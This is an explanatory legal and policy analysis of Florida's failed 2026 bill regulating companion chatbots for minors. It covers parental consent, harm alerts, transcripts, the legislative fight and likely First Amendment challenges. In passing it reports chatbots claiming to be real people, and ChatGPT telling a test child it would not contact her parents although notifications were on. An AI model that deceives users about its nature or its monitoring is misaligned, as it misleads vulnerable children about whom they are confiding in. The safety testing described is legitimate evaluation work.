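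The reminder is easiest to defend when a chatbot claims to be a real person, as Garcia says many characters on Character.AI did, because a child who half believes the claim needs to be corrected. Florida's notice would also have included an instruction to take a break, which could help some teenagers stop for the night even if it didn't weaken their attachment to the chatbot.

### Privacy and unsafe homes

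A parent's right to read every conversation is easy to defend for a young child, but much harder for a 16-year-old who uses a chatbot to work out what they think about sex, religion or their parents' divorce. Namvarpour and colleagues found users who valued companion chatbots for comfort, exploring their identity and rehearsing difficult conversations. A teenager who knows that a parent may read the transcript will probably say less, or switch to a service the parent can't access.

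The danger is greatest when the parent contributes to the teenager's problems. In Common Sense Media's tests, an invented 14-year-old living with an abusive father wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The Florida bill made no exception for such a child. An alert would have gone to the consenting parent, who could also have asked for every past conversation, including any in which the child described the abuse. A child who needed an abusive parent's permission to open an account might have lost access to the chatbot altogether.

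Secrecy can also put teenagers at risk without their realizing it. In one Common Sense Media test, ChatGPT presented itself as nonjudgmental and said it would not contact the user's parents, although parental notifications were on. That is a poor way to treat a child who is deciding whether to confide. Supporters of parental access can fairly say that most parents are not abusive and that a child in crisis needs an adult who can act. These are good reasons to tell a parent about an emergency, but much weaker reasons to give the parent months of unrelated conversations.

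### Alternatives

Alerts without transcripts would keep most of the benefit for a child in danger while intruding much less on privacy. OpenAI already takes this approach. Its controls don't let parents read a teenager's chats, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. Ersoz and colleagues suggest adding short summaries that protect the child's privacy. A law could also let a teenager name another trusted adult to receive alerts, which would help teenagers whose homes are unsafe.

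Safer design protects children whose parents never get involved. Christine Hunschofsky's bill, HB 659, took this approach, and WLRN reports that the bill would also have made companies tell the state each year how often their chatbots referred users to crisis services. The evidence on whether companies can make chatbots safer is mixed. ChatGPT refused all of Common Sense Media's romantic and sexual role-play prompts, both before and after the August launch. After the launch, it named a hotline for 77% of suicide and self-harm prompts, down from 88%, but across all the serious mental health prompts it encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult more often than before.

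Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) found that chatbots that handled brief exchanges well missed warning signs in longer conversations, which are closer to how teenagers use companion chatbots. A law on chatbot design would therefore need to require tests of whole conversations, preferably ones lasting weeks.

The most drastic option is to exclude minors, as Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to do the same with ChatGPT until it can show that its protections work. Fowler (2026) makes the same demand on behalf of the group's research institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. Ambrose opposes blanket bans because they cut children off from useful tools. Exclusion does not depend on attentive parents, but it depends heavily on identifying minors, because a teenager who passes as an adult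 is neither excluded nor covered by the teen safeguards.

Excluding teenagers from companion apps built around romance and role-play looks reasonable, since they would lose relatively little. For general assistants, better crisis responses combined with alerts seem preferable to a ban or full parental access.

### Applying the rules to Sewell's case

If the Florida bill had been in force when Sewell opened his account in April 2023, Character.AI would have needed a parent's consent, provided that he gave his real age or the company had other signs of it. The app accepted children of 12 and over, so he had no obvious reason to lie about his age at first, but a request for a parent's permission might have given him one.

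If the request had reached his parents, they would at least have known that the app existed. They probably would not have refused, because they thought of AI as a creative game and the age rating would have reassured them. To see a reason to refuse, they would have had to look at the app more closely than most parents do.

If his parents had consented to his using the app, they could have blocked it at night once he began sleeping badly. This would have worked better than taking his phone, because a limit on the account would also have applied on the old devices he searched for. But they would have had to suspect the app, and his therapist was advising less time on social media. The transcripts could have corrected that mistake and given the therapist useful information, if anyone had thought to read them.

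The duty to block sexual material did not depend on his parents, so it might have prevented the most explicit role-play if the company knew or recklessly ignored his age. Hourly reminders would have interrupted his conversations, but they would have changed the outcome only if he had believed the character was real or had logged off when prompted.

The harm alert would have had the best chance of helping Sewell. If he wrote about suicide as Garcia alleges, an alert at that point would have given his parents information that neither they nor the therapist had. It would have helped only if the software detected the danger within a role-play, the company sent the alert promptly, and his parents found help that worked.

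Another rule would have let parents ask a platform to close their child's account, but the platform would have had ten business days to do it. Sewell's parents confiscated his phone on Friday, February 23, 2024. If they had also made a request that day, Character.AI would have had until March 8 to close his account, and Sewell died on February 28. His parents might have cut off access sooner by using the controls on days and hours, if they had known that he was trying to log in on other devices.

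The last exchange would probably not have triggered an alert by itself, because a promise to "come home" sounds like part of the story. The bill also did not regulate how the character answered.

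## Why the bill failed and whether its rules would survive in court

DeSantis's allies filed the bill on December 22, 2025, two Senate committees approved it 10-0 and 18-0, and the full Senate passed it 35-2 on March 4, according to LegiScan's record of its progress, *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026). It reached the House the next day and stayed in "messages", the queue for bills from the other chamber, until it died on March 13. A similar House bill, HB 1395, died in a subcommittee the same day, and so did Hunschofsky's HB 659.

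DeSantis tried again in April. He had called a special session mainly to redraw Florida's congressional districts, and he added AI to the agenda. Senator Jason Brodeur refiled the bill as SB 2-D, and the Senate passed it 37-1 on April 28. The House again refused to take it up.

### Why the House refused

Daniel Perez, the Republican speaker of the House, said in April that the House would not consider the subject because no House member had filed a bill on it before the session began. Mitchell (2026), in *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*, quotes DeSantis complaining that "not a single Republican House member could even be bothered to file a bill". But the Senate passed its own bill that day, and in principle the House could have voted on that.

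Perez's main objection was that AI rules belong to the federal government. In a television interview before the session, quoted in WLRN's *Florida’s ‘AI Bill of Rights’* (2026), he said that neither President Trump's executive order on AI nor the legislation proposed in Congress gave states a mandate to produce "50 different proposals on artificial intelligence". Mitchell reports that the White House had pressed the same view on Perez and his staff, contacting them about opposing the bill, and had put similar pressure on legislators in Missouri, Tennessee and Utah over their AI child safety bills.

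DeSantis said the House had caved to Big Tech, according to Axios' *Florida House snubs DeSantis again, punting AI and vaccine bills*. Some circumstantial evidence supports this. Leading the Future, a political fundraising group that Mitchell links to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed Perez the week before the special session. But the House had already let the bill die in March, and a source close to its leadership told Mitchell's outlet that Perez opposed it because he wanted the federal government to lead. The group may have endorsed him for a position he already held.

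The House's quarrel with DeSantis probably mattered too. On the day it turned down the AI bill, it did the same to his bill to end vaccine mandates for schoolchildren, which had nothing to do with federal AI policy. Axios describes DeSantis as near the end of his term, with most of his influence over Republican legislators gone. A chatbot bill with a different sponsor might have done better, although HB 659 had a Democratic sponsor and got no further.

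### What federal policy left to the states

Perez was right that no federal document told states to regulate AI, but states do not need a federal mandate to pass laws. They can legislate on most subjects unless the Constitution or a valid federal law prevents it, and an executive order alone cannot displace a state law.

Trump signed the order, Executive Order 14365, in December 2025, a week after DeSantis announced his plan. Axios' *Inside Florida's push to regulate AI* describes it as calling for AI to be regulated exclusively at the federal level. That is its general aim, and it told White House officials to draft legislation overriding state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. But it barred them from proposing to override otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, an exception that Florida's rules on minors' accounts would seem to fit.

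However, the exception restricts only what the officials may propose to Congress. A separate part of the order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The bill also went beyond child safety, and some of its other rules, such as its restrictions on selling users' data, had no comparable exception. The White House could therefore have objected to the bill as a whole without contradicting the order.

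The White House's March 2026 legislative framework is less favorable to Florida. In it, the White House asked Congress to override burdensome state AI laws but to let states keep enforcing generally applicable laws that protect children. A ban on child sexual abuse material is generally applicable because it covers such images whether a person or an AI system made them. A consent rule written only for companion chatbots is harder to describe as generally applicable. The White House also asked Congress to give parents account controls, however, so its position on the substance was close to DeSantis's.

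A U.S. Senate bill, the CHATBOT Act, comes even closer to what DeSantis wanted. Republicans Ted Cruz and John Curtis introduced it with Democrats Brian Schatz and Adam Schiff. According to the summary in the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act*, a company would have to notify a parent and obtain verifiable consent before a minor could create an AI chatbot account. Children under 13 would need a "Family Account", with safeguards that start at their most protective settings and that parents can adjust. Teenagers could have one too, but without it their safeguards would be fixed at the strictest level.

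The federal bill is broader than Florida's because it covers AI chatbots in general, so its application to ChatGPT would not depend on whether ChatGPT asks unprompted questions about feelings. It also requires *verifiable* consent, which Florida's bill did not. A teenager whose parents consent and then ignore the controls would still get the strictest settings.

The CHATBOT Act makes parental consent look less like an eccentric state policy, but it also gives some support to Perez's preference for one national rule. It does not show that Florida had to wait for Congress. A pending bill does not override state rules, and an enacted one would do so only as far as Congress intended or the two conflicted. Carson Good, whom DeSantis had appointed to the board that governs Florida's state universities, told Mitchell he could not understand why so many Florida Republicans trusted the federal government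 to protect the state's children.

### Objections from the industry and from Senator Grall

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Apple, Google and Meta, opposed the bill in a letter that Axios quotes. It argued that companies develop and deploy AI systems nationally and globally, and that "fragmented state laws" make it harder to offer features in a particular state and could undermine free expression online.

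Fragmentation would be a bigger problem for some rules than for others. A company could meet both Florida's hourly reminder rule and California's three-hourly one by sending a reminder every hour. Companies also already face differing disclosure rules. The Florida Senate's staff noted that Colorado, Maine, Texas and Utah have recently required companies to tell consumers when they are dealing with AI. Parental consent would cost more to accommodate. A company would have to identify its Florida users and build a separate sign-up process for the minors among them, or ask for consent everywhere. A small company might leave the state rather than do either.

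Erin Grall, a Republican and the only senator to vote no in April, objected for the opposite reason. In *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*, Costeines (2026) reports that Grall argued the bill's words did not match the rights people would actually have when AI harmed them, and that Floridians would believe the legislature had taken meaningful action when it had not. She also called the bill's parental opt-out "permissive", in a passage about technology in schools.

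Grall's criticism is fair to the bill's list of rights, which was largely symbolic, but less fair to the rules on minors' accounts, which came with penalties and a right to sue. Still, harm alerts could give parents false reassurance. A parent who expects the company to send an alert may watch the child less closely, and the tests of ChatGPT suggest that the alerts often don't arrive.

### The ruling on Florida's social media law

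If Florida passed such a bill, technology companies would almost certainly challenge it under the First Amendment. The state might reply that a chatbot's output is not speech, a question Judge Conway left open in Garcia's case. Relying on that argument would be risky, because teenagers' own messages to a chatbot are speech even if the replies are not, and a consent rule restricts both.

Courts usually apply one of two tests to laws that restrict speech. A law that restricts speech because of its topic or message is *content based* and generally faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. It must serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than it has to. A law that applies regardless of topic is *content neutral* and faces intermediate scrutiny. It must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

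The litigation over HB 3, Florida's 2024 social media law, is the best guide to how the state would fare in court. According to MediaPost's *Florida Can Enforce Social Media Restrictions*, the law applies only to platforms that have features such as autoplay or visible "like" counts and where at least 10% of users under 16 spend an average of two or more hours a day. CCIA and another trade group, NetChoice, sued in October 2024. Judge Mark Walker of the federal court in Tallahassee blocked enforcement in 2025, writing that young people "are people, not mere people-in-waiting or extensions of their parents".

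The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, disagreed with Walker twice. On November 25, 2025, in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier*, a divided panel let the state enforce HB 3 during the appeal. On October 14, 2026, a panel ruled 3-0 that the law is likely constitutional and threw out Walker's injunction.

In its October opinion, the court accepted that HB 3 implicates the First Amendment but found it content neutral. Judge Kevin Newsom wrote that the law applies "wholly without regard to the topics discussed", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media* (2026). He added that Truth Social, Trump's network, is as likely to fall under the law as Instagram. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and concluded that HB 3 would probably pass because it does not burden substantially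 more speech than necessary to protect minors from social media addiction. The Free Speech Center's *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law* (2026) reports that the judges stressed the law's narrowness, since it covers only platforms that children use heavily and that combine algorithms with at least one addictive feature.

The ruling was on a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law until the court has decided the case. The judges had to predict who would win and could still reach a different result on a full record. The case now returns to court in Tallahassee, and NetChoice says it is evaluating its options.

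### How the chatbot rules compare with HB 3

The chatbot bill's parental consent rule is the one closest to HB 3. Both regulate who may hold an account without dictating what anyone discusses. The chatbot bill would be easier to defend than HB 3 because it has no outright ban for children under 14 and does not require adults to prove their age.

In other ways the bill is broader than HB 3. It covers 16- and 17-year-olds and has no usage threshold, so even a companion app that hardly any children used would need consent. The Eleventh Circuit relied on HB 3's narrowness, and Florida would lose part of that argument. The state would also need evidence of harm, which for companion chatbots still consists largely of surveys that cannot establish cause and individual lawsuits.

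Companies could also argue that the consent rule is not content neutral, because the bill defines a companion chatbot partly by the questions it asks about emotions. But when the trade groups argued that HB 3 singled out websites for their "social subject matter", the majority answered in November 2025 that the law defines platforms "by reference to a form of expression, not a subject matter", as CBS News reported. Florida could reasonably argue that asking users unprompted how they feel is also a form of interaction.

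The exclusion for video games is harder to defend because a game character loses it by discussing certain subjects, such as self-harm. Whether the rules apply can therefore depend directly on the topic of conversation, which is close to the opposite of what Newsom praised in HB 3. The legislature could reduce the legal risk by basing the exclusion on how a character works, such as whether it remembers the player between sessions.

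Consent rules face a more basic objection. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The majority doubted that a state may stop children from receiving protected speech unless their parents agree first. But in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, applying only intermediate scrutiny. *Restricting Minors’ Access to Social Media*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, identifies the reach of these two decisions as one of the main disputes in the HB 3 litigation. A challenger to the chatbot bill would rely on *Brown*, and the state would rely on *Paxton* and its HB 3 victory.

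*Paxton* helps the state most with the duty to block sexual material. That duty is based on content, but it uses the definition of material that is obscene for minors, which the Supreme Court has long let states keep from children. The duty is harder to apply in practice, because a chatbot writes each reply afresh, unlike a website that can put an age check in front of a fixed collection of videos. A cautious company might block a 17-year-old's legitimate questions about sex along with explicit role-play. The bill required only "reasonable measures", which should ease this problem.

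The reminders raise a different problem because they would force companies to say something, and HB 3's account restrictions offer little guidance on compelled speech. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may require businesses to include purely factual and uncontroversial information in their advertising, and courts have extended that rule to some other commercial disclosures. A reminder that the chatbot is not human is clearly factual, but a reminder to take a break is advice and therefore more vulnerable to challenge. A company could also argue that a notice repeated every hour during a private conversation is too unlike an advertisement for *Zauderer* to apply.

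Parental controls fall somewhere in between. Like HB 3, limits on hours don't depend on what the child talks about, and a parent would set them, not the state. Letting parents read transcripts is riskier because it would chill conversations that show no sign of danger. A harm alert without transcripts would be easier to justify as no broader than necessary, although companies could still object to having to monitor and report on conversations.

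Florida could therefore probably defend a narrower version of its consent rule, but the HB 3 decision would not be enough to defend the whole bill. It would help even less with a law on how chatbots talk about suicide, because that law would directly regulate the content of their replies, though it might do more for a teenager in Sewell's position.

### Florida in December 2026

Since the bill failed, state officials have turned to other powers. *DeSantis administration moving to regulate AI from pre-K to Ph.D* (Waagmeester, 2026) reports that education officials moved in August 2026 to set AI policies for public education from pre-kindergarten to doctoral programs. One proposed rule would require all 28 state colleges to adopt policies on matters such as cheating, coursework and grading. These measures cover AI in education and do little about companion apps that teenagers use at home.

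Attorney General James Uthmeier has been more aggressive. In April his office opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after prosecutors reviewed ChatGPT's conversations with Phoenix Ikner, who is accused of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. On June 1 the state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company had marketed ChatGPT as safe, deceived parents and put children at risk. State AG Report's *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable* describes both cases and his September proposal to make companies liable when their chatbots are involved in crimes. The lawsuit shows that Florida can pursue chatbot companies without the bill, but the state has to prove its case under general laws that don't specifically require companies to obtain consent or send alerts.

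On October 22, eight days after the HB 3 ruling, Uthmeier proposed the SAFE Screens Act. WFTV's *Florida proposal would limit teens’ social media use to two hours* (2026) reports that social media apps would have to shut out users aged 14 to 17 starting at 11 p.m. and limit them to two hours a day and 60 hours a month. The daily limit already comes to 60 hours in a 30-day month, so the monthly limit adds almost nothing. The state would set these limits, which the chatbot bill left to parents. The proposal would need the legislature's approval.

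DeSantis could not run for a third consecutive term and leaves office in January 2027. His successor is Byron Donalds, a Trump-backed Republican congressman who led the Democrat David Jolly by 50.1% to 48.7% when the Associated Press called the race (Cameron and Commander, 2026, *Byron Donalds beats David Jolly, becoming Florida's first Black governor*). WLRN reports that Donalds received $5 million in March from one of the leading pro-AI political groups. The donation suggests that the industry expected him to be friendlier than DeSantis, but it does not show what he would do with a bill limited to children.

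Supporters would have to start again with a new bill in the next regular session, which begins on March 2, 2027. They will no longer face Perez as speaker, since his term ended in November. Brodeur called the bill "probably dead" in April but told Mitchell he expects the legislature will have to return to AI every year as the technology develops.
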